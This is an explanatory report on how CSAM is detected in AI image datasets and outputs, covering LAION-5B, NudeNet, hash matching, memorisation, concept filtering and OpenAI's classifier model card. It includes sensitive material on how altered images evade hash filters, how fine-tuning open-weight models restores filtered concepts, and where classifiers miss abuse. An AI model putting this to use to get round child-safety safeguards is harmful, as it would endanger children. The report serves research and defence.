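| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION removed 2,236 links because the lists overlapped. These included the 1,008 that Thiel's study had confirmed.

The overlap gives an estimate of how much exact matching against the two charities' lists would have missed. Those lists matched at most 1,147 of the links, so at least 1,089, or nearly half, matched only Thiel's list, even though it was about 5,000 times shorter than the other two combined. His list presumably came from his own search of LAION-5B, which had also used PhotoDNA and a classifier. Some of the images that only his list matched may have been slightly different copies of items on the charities' lists, and others may not have been on those lists at all. LAION's figures do not separate the two groups.

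LAION says many of the links are probably dead, so it calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the number of links to potential CSAM known to its partners, and concludes that the figure refutes claims of many thousands. This reasoning holds only for exact copies, because LAION's check would have missed resized ones. The figure also leaves out images that weren't on any hash list. It is therefore probably too low as an estimate of how much CSAM the dataset linked to when LAION compiled it.

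LAION also removed entries that had matched nothing. Nearly all the matched images had an unsafe score above 0.99, so it dropped every entry that scored above 0.95 and had a suspicious caption, about 65 million entries. A second, stricter version of the dataset leaves out 176 million entries to exclude most sexual content. Even the milder filter removed about 29,000 entries for every matched link, compared with about 250 for every confirmed image in Amazon's scan. LAION could accept this loss because it was only deleting links, and they made up 1.1% of the dataset.

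The 0.95 cut-off may be less safe than it looks. Thiel searched mainly among high-scoring entries, which partly explains why the images he found had high scores. LAION's log also includes 92 of his samples that scored below 0.95.

### Why a dataset of links is hard to keep clean

A company that stores its own training images can delete one and know that it is gone, but LAION could not do this because other people already had copies of the links and, in many cases, the pictures. Everyone who has a copy must clean it separately. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that open datasets of this kind are hard to clean or to stop from spreading because no central authority hosts the data.

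A website may also replace or delete a linked picture at any time, so two developers who use the same list of links a year apart will train on different pictures. Once a link is dead, nobody can use it to check the picture, but anyone who downloaded the picture earlier may still have it.

LAION's stored hashes help with this problem. A developer can compare each downloaded file's hash with the one stored in early 2023 and discard the file if they differ. This keeps out pictures that nobody has checked, including any that somebody has deliberately put behind an old link. But the developer also loses any harmless photograph that a website has resized since then.

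Publishing a corrected dataset can do harm by revealing what was removed. If LAION had removed only the suspect links, anyone could have found them by comparing the old and new versions. Thiel told Hendrix that he had started out hoping to find and remove the images, but that this problem made him less optimistic. He came to think that such datasets needed substantial reformulation, such as removing all explicit material or all images of children. LAION hid the 2,236 links by removing tens of millions of other entries with them. People with the old dataset can delete everything that is missing from Re-LAION-5B without learning which of those entries were suspect.

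A dataset that passes a check against hash lists can later fail the same check, because the lists keep growing. LAION checked its links against the lists as they stood in July 2024, and the list keepers have added many items since. The stored hashes make it easy to repeat the check for exact copies. To repeat it with a perceptual hash, anyone who had not kept the pictures' perceptual hashes would have to download the pictures again, and by then more of the links would be dead.

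Correcting the dataset does not change models already trained on it. Thiel estimated that thousands of models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and believed most of the harm came from the models rather than the dataset. Early filtering is therefore more valuable than later cleaning. The people responsible for LAION-5B had missed at least one warning. According to 404 Media, somebody reported a suspicious entry on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI datasets and models, in August 2022. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway.

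### NudeNet

Storing a dataset's images together makes them easier to check, but someone still has to check them. NudeNet, which researchers use to train nudity detectors, contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* (2025), the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) reported finding nearly 680 images in NudeNet that it knew or suspected to be sexual abuse and exploitation material or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. C3P used image matching and manual review but did not search for previously unseen abuse material, so this count is also a lower bound.

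The collection had been available to download from Academic Torrents since June 2019. After C3P sent a removal notice, the images it had identified were no longer available there. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. C3P looked at 50 of them and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier or model.

About one image in 1,000 in NudeNet was known or suspected abuse or other harmful material, compared with one matched link in 2.6 million in LAION-5B. The counts aren't strictly comparable, since C3P used a broader category and looked at the images, but the gap is large enough to change how a filter performs. If a developer scanned NudeNet with a filter that had a false-match rate of 0.11%, the rate Amazon's filter would have had if it scanned a billion files, it would flag about 770 harmless images. If it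 also caught all 680 harmful ones, 47% of its matches would be correct, compared with 0.4% of Amazon's. An organisation allowed to view the images could check all 1,450 matches in about two hours.

That estimate may be too favourable, because the false-match rate could be higher in a collection of similar pictures, as it was for celebrity portraits. Even so, list matching is most necessary, and easiest to check by hand, in datasets like collections of sexual images.

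### Who would try to fool a data filter

None of these cases involved a known attack on the filter, so how much attacks matter for training data has to be inferred. Somebody who posts an abuse image online usually wants other people to see it, and gains little if an AI developer also collects it. A forced match has little effect if the developer only deletes the file. If the developer reports matches automatically, someone could do more damage by posting forged pictures on public websites, causing a flood of useless reports like the one Amazon caused by accident.

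Evasion is the larger concern, even if nobody is trying to evade the data filter itself. People alter abuse images to get them past the filters of social networks and file hosts, and a scraper may collect those altered copies. Altered copies could also make up a larger share of what the scraper collects than of what people originally uploaded, because the platforms will have removed many of the unaltered ones. Suppose people upload 1,000 copies of listed images to a platform, 20 of them altered. If the platform's filter catches 95% of the unaltered copies and 10% of the altered ones, 49 unaltered and 18 altered copies remain, which raises the altered share from 2% to 27%.

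If the developer then runs the same hash function, threshold and list on the same files, it will catch none of the 67, because the comparison will give the same result. A looser threshold, a different hash function or a newer list could catch some of them. This is a good argument for using Amazon's over-inclusive threshold to decide what to delete. The argument is weaker for files from websites that do no matching of their own, where even a standard filter will find copies. PhotoDNA found known images behind links to mainstream social networks as well as adult sites, so plenty of recognisable copies were evidently still online in 2023.

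Unaltered copies that a filter misses probably matter at least as much as altered ones. Some images in LAION-5B appeared up to eight times, and a filter that misses one of several identical copies misses all of them. A model is then more likely to produce something resembling the repeated image.

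## Screening what a model generates

Hash matching is poorly suited to screening what an image model generates, because most generated images are new. A typical image generator gradually turns random noise into a picture that fits the user's prompt, so the same prompt produces a different picture when the noise is different. A prohibited output will therefore seldom be close enough to anything on a hash list to match, however good the hash function is.

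Matching can still help when a model reproduces an image from its training data, when a user uploads a listed image, or when someone shares a generated image that is already on a list.

Otherwise, nearly all matches on outputs would be false. Suppose a service generates 10 million portraits a day and compares them with a million-entry list. At PhotoDNA's false-match rates on celebrity faces, about 510 portraits would match by accident each day at the stricter threshold and 16,000 at the looser one. If the model also reproduced one listed image a day, only about one match in 500 would be correct even at the stricter threshold. The real number of false matches is probably lower. Blocking a harmless output does little damage, because the user can generate another picture. Reporting the user to NCMEC based on such a match would be much harder to justify.

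### Combining things learned separately

A developer could remove every known abuse image from its training data and still train a model that can produce new ones. US law defines CSAM by two elements, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, point out that a model may learn each element from other pictures and combine them without having seen CSAM.

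Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation and usually study it with harmless pictures. For *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), Sethi, Zeng and colleagues trained small image models from scratch on four simple shapes in eight colours, which make 32 combinations. When the training data included three quarters of the combinations, the models drew all the missing ones correctly. When it included 11 of the 32, they got the shape right 93% of the time and the colour 95% of the time.

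The models failed at other combinations. When Sethi and colleagues asked for a particular number of a particular shape, the models got the shape right only 10% of the time, even after training on three quarters of the combinations. They also did badly with sizes and positions well outside the range they had seen. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) describes a similar test on photographs of faces, with models that had seen four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. How well they handled the other four depended partly on the training method. A developer therefore can't tell from the training data alone which missing combinations a model can produce.

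To remove one of the two elements as well, Thorn and another non-profit, All Tech Is Human, recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. According to Global Child Exploitation Policy, eleven AI developers publicly committed in 2024 to the two organisations' wider "Safety by Design" principles.

Creţu and colleagues tested how much protection a developer would gain by removing pictures of children from training data. They tried more than 20 automated ways of finding such pictures, and the best found 94% of them. If 5% of a billion training images showed children, that method would miss three million. They then trained models on filtered data and asked for pictures of a child wearing glasses, as a legal and ethical substitute for CSAM. Filtering made these pictures harder to obtain, but at most 12 prompts gave a high chance of getting one. The children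 in the pictures also looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models.

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and Creţu and colleagues found that this could restore the missing concept even after perfect filtering. They conclude that current methods of filtering children out of training data give limited protection to models that a company keeps on its own servers and none to models that anyone can download. The filtering also weakened harmless abilities, such as drawing playgrounds. A child wearing glasses may be easier or harder for a model to compose than CSAM, so the number of prompts can't be applied directly to CSAM. The result still shows that a model can generate a concept after most examples of it have been removed from the training data.

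Filtering training data with a hash list removes far less than this. Its main benefit for outputs is that the model cannot memorise the pictures the filter removes.

### Memorised training images

An image model has memorised a training picture if it can generate a near-copy of it. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) describes models that generate nearly identical copies of a training picture when given its original caption, even from different starting noise. If the training picture was a listed abuse image, a hash matcher could recognise such an output as it would any other copy.

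Models mostly memorise pictures that appear many times in the training data. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reported near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and found that memorisation was orders of magnitude more likely for repeated images than for unrepeated ones.

Removing duplicates before training reduces memorisation but does not eliminate it. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), researchers at Stability AI, a developer of Stable Diffusion, examined the 350,000 most-duplicated images in a training set. They looked for captions that kept producing almost the same picture, which is a sign of memorisation. Models trained without near-duplicates had a fifth as many potentially memorised images. *MemBench* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion 2, whose training data had been deduplicated, still reproduced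 some training images, though fewer than before.

Hash matching may therefore prevent more memorised copies when it is used on training data than it catches when used on outputs. If a developer has already checked the training data against a hash list, the model can have memorised only the abuse images that the check missed, and the same check on outputs would probably miss most of them again. Checking outputs is more useful when the list has grown since training, or when the developer has built on someone else's model and cannot inspect its training data.

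It can also be hard to tell whether an output is a copy. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) reports a test on 61 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was known to have memorised. For each image, a neural network built to detect copies measured how closely a set of outputs (typically about 21) resembled the original. It did the same for training images that the model had not memorised.

The test failed to confirm 25 of the 61 memorised images. In all 25 cases, the outputs resembled the original less closely than the outputs for one unmemorised image resembled that image. A similarity cut-off strict enough to exclude every unmemorised image would therefore miss at least 41% of the memorised ones. A less cautious statistical procedure confirmed eight of the 25. Filtering outputs is harder than this test, because a filter must usually judge a single picture and may have only a fingerprint of the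 original.

Some memorised outputs are also only partial copies. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) distinguishes verbatim memorisation from template memorisation, in which the model keeps much of a training picture's composition but varies the rest. Whether a perceptual hash matches a partial copy depends on how much of the picture has changed. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (Chen, Vice and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that combines similarity in small areas, in texture and in overall meaning. Such a detector needs the original pictures, or features computed from them, and existing CSAM hash lists contain neither.

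Zhao and colleagues intervene during generation, steering the picture away from the training image while keeping it faithful to the prompt. This has an advantage over a filter for ordinary pictures because the user still gets an image, but a developer would want to refuse a prohibited request altogether.

### Filters for copied text

Text filters have a similar problem. Developers of language models sometimes block outputs that repeat known passages word for word, usually to protect copyright or privacy. GitHub, for example, added an option to its programming assistant Copilot to block suggestions that match roughly 150 characters of public code.

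A simple text filter looks for runs of consecutive words that also appear in a protected text. Suppose a protected passage reads "the ship left the harbour before the storm arrived" and the filter blocks any run of four words from it. The sentence "the ship left its harbour before a storm arrived" gets through because the two share no run of four words, although seven of its nine words are the same. A filter that blocked runs of three would catch it, but would also block every other sentence containing "the ship left". Choosing the run length is much like choosing a threshold for a perceptual hash.

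In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter of this kind that works while the model is writing. Before the model adds each token (a word or part of a word), the program checks whether it would complete a run of tokens found in the training data. If so, the program makes the model choose another. It stores the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact record that never misses a stored entry but occasionally reports one that isn't there. A record of the repeated ten-token runs in 800 gigabytes of training text took up only 1.6 gigabytes.

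The filter prevented exact copying, but the models still produced close paraphrases of passages they had memorised, sometimes when nobody had tried to get around the filter. In unfiltered text, Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as much memorisation when they counted near-copies as well as exact ones. They warn that their measure of similarity is imprecise and may both overcount and undercount. The models they tested are now old, but the difference between copying words and copying content doesn't depend on the model.

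Exact text filters and cryptographic hashes both require an exact match, while perceptual hashes tolerate some changes. But a perceptual hash may still miss the visual equivalent of a paraphrase, a new picture with the same content, such as a known victim in a different pose. Its pixels may be arranged so differently that any threshold loose enough to catch it would also match large numbers of unrelated pictures. NCMEC reports that offenders use AI to make such pictures from existing abuse imagery of known victims.

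### Listed images that users upload

Hash matching works best on files that users supply. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users upload CSAM to ChatGPT and ask for a detailed description, while others upload it as part of a sexual role-play. The prohibited output would be text in both cases, so comparing generated images with a hash list would find nothing. Matching the upload can stop the request before the model answers.

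If a user uploads a listed image and asks for changes, the original is likely to match, but the edited version may not. A developer should therefore check the upload against the list before the model edits it.

NCMEC's figures suggest that misuse of existing files is common. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* sorts the AI-related reports the center received in 2025, excluding Amazon's 1.1 million. The last column of the table shows what a hash matcher could contribute in each case.

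| Subject of the report | Reports | What a hash matcher could find |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000+ | The file, if it is listed |
| Trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ | The uploaded file, if it is listed |
| Generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ | Only images already found and listed |
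| CSAM in training data | 12,000+ | Copies of listed items |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ | Usually nothing |
| Unclear how AI was involved | 200,000+ | Unknown |

An earlier version of NCMEC's page put the unclear group at more than 133,000, so the breakdown is still changing.

Reports in the first two rows outnumber those about generating or possessing AI-made CSAM by 25 to one, but the counts partly reflect which abuse is easier to detect. Companies can automatically find files on a hash list but may not notice a new image, so misuse of existing files isn't necessarily 25 times as common. NCMEC also doesn't say how many of the uploaded files were on a hash list.

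Someone can take an ordinary photograph of a child from social media and use a "nudify" app to make a sexual image from it. Hash matching won't flag the uploaded photograph, which is lawful, or the generated image, which is new. It can't help until someone finds the generated image.

### Generated images that are already on a list

Once reviewers have added a generated image to a hash list, hash matching can recognise copies of it as it would those of any other picture, whether they appear on a social network, in a prompt to an image editor or in data a developer has scraped for training. NCMEC offers companies a list of AI-generated CSAM alongside its lists of known CSAM and exploitative content, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for software developers.

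NCMEC does not appear to publish the size of the AI list. Its staff had labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated by the end of 2025, but some of those may not be on the list. Companies had marked as AI-generated only about 11,000 of the files they reported, so NCMEC's staff evidently have to recognise most of them without a label from the company. This is becoming harder. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that many generated images look indistinguishable from photographs.

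Keeping a separate list for AI-generated material helps companies and police treat it differently from other abuse material. The IWF notes that AI-generated abuse imagery is not illegal in every EU country, so a company may need to know which list a file has matched before deciding whether to report it. Police also need to know whether a picture records the abuse of a child they could rescue. AI-generated material can still involve a real child. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of such material identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

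Matching against a list of known generated images can reduce the sharing of those images, but it cannot stop anyone from making more. Suppose an offender generates 1,000 images and list keepers find 20 of them. If those 20 account for 80% of all later sharing, a matcher that catches 95% of copies will stop 76% of the sharing, even though the list covers only 2% of the images. If the offender shares a different image each time, the same list will stop almost nothing. The benefit depends on how often people share old images rather than make new ones, and no list keeper appears to have measured this.

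Hash lists also lag behind generation, because a model can produce an image in seconds while NCMEC reviews each item at least three times before listing it. A company can shorten the delay by keeping its own list. OpenAI matches uploads against items its internal child safety team has flagged, as well as against Thorn's list, so in principle it could recognise a generated image as soon as its staff had flagged it. Other companies would still have to wait for the hash unless OpenAI shared it through one of the exchanges NCMEC runs.

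Victims can start the process too. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* describes British under-18s who report nude or sexual images of themselves that they say somebody has faked or manipulated. Children in the UK can use the Report Remove service to ask for such images to be taken down or blocked. Blocking the images victims report may be the best use of a list of generated images, because a child who finds one fake circulating at school mainly needs people to stop sharing that picture.

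### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

The IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The monthly rate was therefore about 2.8 times that of the previous year.

Both totals count photorealistic still images that IWF analysts judged illegal. They exclude videos and any image that nobody reported and no analyst found, so they do not estimate how many images people generated or how many are in circulation. The IWF warns that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look.

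A few large finds can change the totals considerably. In 2025, the IWF identified 8,029 illegal AI-generated images and videos in 491 reports, an average of 16 per report. The previous year's average was about 36, from 193 reports. Reports rose by 154%, but items rose by only about 15%.

Using 2025 as the baseline also makes the recent increase look larger. Of that year's 8,029 items, 3,443 were videos, which leaves 4,586 still images. (This is slightly more than the 4,512 in the half-year comparison, so the two series seem to count slightly different things.) The same calculation gives about 7,000 still images for 2024, when the IWF found only 13 videos. The number of stills fell by about a third in 2025, possibly because offenders had moved to video as new open-source video models appeared. The first half of 2026 was about 80% above the average half-year in 2024, which is still a steep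 rise but well short of 2.8 times.

Known AI-generated items remain a small part of the IWF's work. It found 8,029 in 2025, while its staff assessed 514,831 images and videos of child sexual abuse that year. A hash list can easily hold all 8,029, but not the unknown number of items that offenders have generated and kept to themselves.

### What developers disclose about their screening

OpenAI publishes more detail than most developers about how it screens for CSAM. It uses hash matching to find known material and runs Thorn's classifier on uploads to look for new material. It also trains its models to refuse prohibited requests and monitors prompts and conversations for abuse. It does not say whether it compares generated images with a hash list. Skipping that comparison would matter little if its other checks on outputs work well, since few outputs would match a listed image.

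Google says it has deployed classifiers that identify AI-generated CSAM and tag it automatically. This should help NCMEC with its labelling problem, but tagging these files is a different task from stopping a model from generating them.

In its guide for developers who build on its models, OpenAI recommends combining hash matching with classifiers, text signals and human review. The guide also notes that OpenAI's standalone moderation tool accepts both text and images, but that its category for sexual content involving minors covers text only. A small developer could easily overlook that an app relying on this tool would not check its generated images for such content. OpenAI tells developers that the tool is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection.

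Neither of OpenAI's documents gives a false-match rate, a threshold or the share of flagged files that reviewers later reject. OpenAI reports all instances of CSAM to NCMEC and immediately bans the accounts involved, so a mistake could be serious for the user. It mentions expert human review when a classifier flags possible abuse, but does not say whether a person also checks hash matches before banning an account. Amazon's experience with training data shows why human review of hash matches matters.

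The law partly explains this silence. OpenAI says that US law forbids developers to test their models with real or simulated CSAM, which makes it hard to measure how much their safeguards miss. The company has supported a New York bill that would give companies clearer legal protection when they work on detecting such material. The IWF reports that the UK government plans to let designated bodies test whether AI models can produce sexual images of children, although companies have no legal duty to test their models before release or to share the results.

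Companies can still measure false matches under this restriction, because doing so doesn't require creating an abuse image. A developer can run its matcher on millions of lawful generated images and count how many it flags, or publish the share of its matches that reviewers reject. With these figures, the size of the list and the threshold, outsiders could judge whether a match justifies blocking an output, and whether it justifies banning a user.

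## Classifiers that recognise new material

A classifier can flag an abuse image that nobody has reported before, because its score depends on what the picture shows, not on whether a copy is on a list. The operator chooses a threshold and flags every image that scores above it. According to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, companies use classifiers to filter uploads, while government bodies and child protection charities use them to prioritise cases, identify victims and reduce how much disturbing material investigators have to see.

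François and colleagues counted fewer than five classifiers for new CSAM on the market in April 2026. Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API made up the overwhelming majority of those that platforms disclosed using. None came with a model card, the short document in which a developer normally explains what a model is for, how well it works and where it fails. OpenAI published the first model card for such a classifier in November 2026.

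### Two ways to build a classifier

The direct method is to train a neural network on confirmed abuse images. The developer takes images that an organisation such as NCMEC or the IWF has verified, adds harmless ones and labels each image as abuse or harmless. A program runs the images through the network, compares each score with the label and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developer tests the network on images held back from training. To access the abuse images, the developer needs an arrangement with an organisation that may lawfully hold them.

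The indirect method needs no abuse images. It combines a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, and flags a picture if the two together suggest a naked child. François and colleagues point out that this method misses abuse images in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. A network trained on real abuse images can detect them.

Errors in the two parts also compound. If the nudity detector recognises 90% of the relevant images and the age model recognises 90% of the children, the two together catch only 81%, provided the errors are independent. The age model is least accurate for people close to 18. The table shows how often it would classify someone as a child under two possible cut-offs, assuming its estimates follow a bell curve around the person's true age with a standard deviation of three years.

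| True age | Estimated under 18 | Estimated under 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 16 | 75% | 95% |
| 20 | 25% | 63% |
| 25 | 1% | 9% |

With a cut-off of 18, the model classifies a quarter of 16-year-olds as adults and a quarter of 20-year-olds as children. A cut-off of 21 flags nearly all 16-year-olds but also most 20-year-olds, which would be a serious problem on a service that hosts lawful pornography. The method can also flag lawful images when it correctly detects both a child and nudity. For example, a family photograph of a toddler in the bath contains both but is normally lawful.

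Direct training has its own weaknesses. The network will probably do worse on kinds of image that were rare in its training data. It also learns the reviewers' judgements, including those on which other experts would disagree. Even a good hash list may be a poor training set, because it may rightly include neutral pictures from abusive series. A network that learned from these as examples of abuse might start to flag ordinary pictures of children.

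According to François and colleagues, a safety engineer comparing classifiers typically cannot find out which method a vendor used, let alone how the product performs on different kinds of image. In their experience, organisations routinely give up on child safety tools because they cannot evaluate them or work out how to integrate them.

### OpenAI's model card

OpenAI announced its classifier alongside other measures in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* on 16 November 2026. On the same day, OpenAI (2026) published the model card, which covers the classifier's architecture, data, training, evaluation and known limitations.

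OpenAI used the direct method. NCMEC helped design, train and evaluate the classifier, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Rodriguez and colleagues report that the partnership gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases. NCMEC's involvement presumably made the work possible, given the legal limits on handling CSAM.

Besides its main score, the classifier gives a signal for whether an abuse image may be AI-generated. Newsroom America reports OpenAI's claim that no other widely available classifier has such a signal. If the signal works well, NCMEC's staff would have to identify fewer AI-generated files themselves.

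The card has a section on deduplication, which is important for any test of new material. Abuse images often circulate in several versions. If one version is in the training data and another is in the test set, the network may be recognising a picture it has already seen. The test would then overstate how well it handles new images.

OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline, on a fixed set of labelled images, and online, on real uploads. Rodriguez and colleagues praise the card's detail on the trade-off between precision and recall. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that the card gives results for both photographic and AI-generated material and explains why precision on a test set can be very different from precision on real traffic.

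ROOST, which makes open-source safety software, also notes that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children. This is surprising, because human reviewers find older teenagers hardest to judge, and a model that relied on estimated age would have the same difficulty. ROOST adds that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video, although most of the items on NCMEC's list in 2023 were videos.

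The classifier is free, but only for organisations that OpenAI approves. These organisations must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's review software, Coop, does both and has worked with the classifier since its launch. ROOST expects that as more organisations gain access to such tools, the number of reports may rise even if the amount of abuse material does not.

ROOST is a partner in the launch, and its founding president, François, is also one of Rodriguez's co-authors, so neither source's assessment of the card is fully independent. The measurements are OpenAI's own. The card calls for shared, independent tests of CSAM detection systems, and ROOST has begun researching how accurate existing tools are.

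### Fewer flags on user uploads

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images users had uploaded. Newsroom America reports that, by OpenAI's estimate, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly as many abusive ones, and that an image it flagged was about twice as likely to show abuse as one the existing tool flagged.

The doubling of precision follows from the 48% reduction in flagged images. If the existing tool flags 1,000 images, the new one flags 520. If both sets contain the same number of abusive images, precision rises by a factor of 1,000 / 520, or about 1.9. The improvement is valuable, but how much it helps users depends on how precise the existing tool was. The table shows three possibilities.

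| Precision of existing tool (hypothetical) | Precision of new classifier | Reduction in false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 10% | 19% | 53% |
| 50% | 96% | 96% |

Nearly all flags are still wrong in the first row, but false flags almost disappear by the last. The existing tool's precision cannot have been much above 52%, because the new classifier's precision would then exceed 100%. So at least about 48% of the existing tool's flags must have been false.

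Two tools that each find 100 abusive images may both have missed 20 others, or 2,000, so their recall could be high or low. They may also have found different images. If only 70 were the same, a company that switched tools would gain 30 images and lose 30, while one that ran both would find 130.

Newsroom America refers to the older product only as OpenAI's "existing tool". OpenAI has used Thorn's classifier on uploads, but that does not establish that the comparison used it. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) reports that the images came from ChatGPT and cautions that results may differ on other services.

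### Results from three partners

Three companies tried the classifier before its release: fal, which runs image and video models for developers; invideo AI, which makes a video generator; and SafetyKit, which sells content moderation tools. Newsroom America gives one result from each company, and the three results measure different things.

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision among high-scoring images |
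| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company banned someone after a flag |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one kind of material |

fal's result is the best evidence that the classifier can find new abuse images in practice. However, it covers only high-confidence flags, and precision is presumably lower among the rest. The other 28% were not necessarily harmless, because reviewers may have been unable to decide about some of them. The number of flags also matters. If fal's reviewers confirmed 18 out of 25, the 95% confidence interval would run from 51% to 88%, whereas 720 out of 1,000 would narrow it to between 69% and 75%.

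The invideo AI figure could be lower than the classifier's precision there, because a company may respond to a correct flag with a warning instead of a ban. It could also be higher, because a company may investigate a mistaken flag and ban the user for something else it finds.

SafetyKit's 90% is impressive only if the classifier rarely flags other drawings, since a program that flagged every cartoon would score 100%. Laws on drawings also differ between countries, so a company that receives such a flag still has to work out which rules apply.

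### Lower recall for images of Black children

The classifier missed a much larger share of abuse images of Black children than of other children. Rodriguez and colleagues report from the model card that its main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Its miss rate for images tagged as Black was therefore 38.7%, which is 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups.

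An overall recall figure could easily have hidden this gap. If 5% of the test images had the tag and recall was 88% for the rest, overall recall would be 86.7%, only 1.3 percentage points lower than with no gap.

The gap may persist even when an offender uploads several images of the same child. If errors were independent, the classifier would miss all three images in a set of three 5.8% of the time at 61.3% recall, and 0.4% of the time at 84.5% recall. But whatever makes one picture of a child hard to classify will often affect the next one too, so the chance of missing all three is probably higher.

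The racial groups are estimates. Random mistakes in the tags would make the gap look smaller than it is. For example, if one in ten images tagged as Black showed a child from a group with 88% recall, the true recall for Black children would be about 58%. But the mistakes may not be random. If dark or blurred pictures were more likely to be tagged as Black, and the classifier also missed more of these pictures whoever was in them, the gap would look larger than it is.

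Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for making the disparity visible, but they expect the company to investigate its causes and show improvement. They warn that, if the test set resembles real cases, abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected. One possible cause is a shortage of such images in the training data. OpenAI depends on other organisations for data, so it cannot easily fix that alone, and they therefore treat the result as a challenge for the whole field. They also want better categories, since US racial categories do not measure physical appearance.

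Rodriguez and colleagues think other child safety classifiers probably have similar biases, because researchers have documented demographic gaps in text moderation and image filtering for years. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* supports this view, citing research by Claudia Peersman of the University of Bristol and colleagues, who found that existing CSAM detection tools frequently perform worse for victims from underrepresented backgrounds. Rodriguez and colleagues also say that greater transparency has reduced racial bias in other areas of image recognition.

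### What other developers disclose

No other maker of a CSAM classifier publishes a model card, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI's gap is better or worse than average. Rodriguez and colleagues think a classifier trained on the UK police's image database, for instance, would probably perform differently.

In its guide for developers, OpenAI recommends the two leading alternatives, Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API, but gives no error rates for either. Safer classifies images and videos and also checks text for signs of exploitation. The Content Safety API assigns each image or video a priority for human review, which is higher when the file is more likely to contain CSAM. Neither Thorn nor Google publishes figures comparable to OpenAI's figures for recall by race.

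François and colleagues blame this silence partly on a lack of competition. They also describe a "tragedy of first movers", in which no developer wants to publish imperfect results while its competitors publish nothing. Rodriguez and colleagues add that companies fear criticism and legal liability. Another objection is that publishing a classifier's weak points would help offenders. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and a company should design its system so that no single weakness can defeat it.

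Independent tests are rare as well. The UK government funded five prototype tools for protecting children on encrypted messaging services and had the research centre REPHRAIN assess them. REPHRAIN's *Evaluation Report*, by Peersman and colleagues, says that this was, to the centre's knowledge, the first independent public evaluation of its kind. Besides precision and recall, the evaluation considered questions such as whether a tool could later be repurposed, for example to analyse private messages or restrict free speech.

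### How the base rate limits precision

Knowing a classifier's recall is not enough to predict how many of its flags will be right. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless images that the classifier flags. Among *N* images, *bN* are prohibited, and the classifier flags *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and it flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by all flags, and *N* cancels out:

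precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

As an illustration, suppose that one image in 100,000 is prohibited, recall is 85% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%. Out of 10 million images, the classifier would produce these results:

| Illustration | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,085 | 9,989,915 | 10,000,000 |

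Precision is about 0.84%, because only 85 of the 10,085 flagged images are abusive. The classifier labels 99.9% of the harmless images correctly, yet reviewers would open about 118 harmless images for each abusive one.

Better recall would hardly help. Even if the classifier found all 100 prohibited images, precision would rise only to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise precision to 7.8%. A higher base rate would have a larger effect. If one image in 1,000 were prohibited, the original classifier would have a precision of 46%, and on a test set in which half the images were prohibited, it would reach 99.9%. Precision on a test set can therefore be a poor guide to precision on real uploads.

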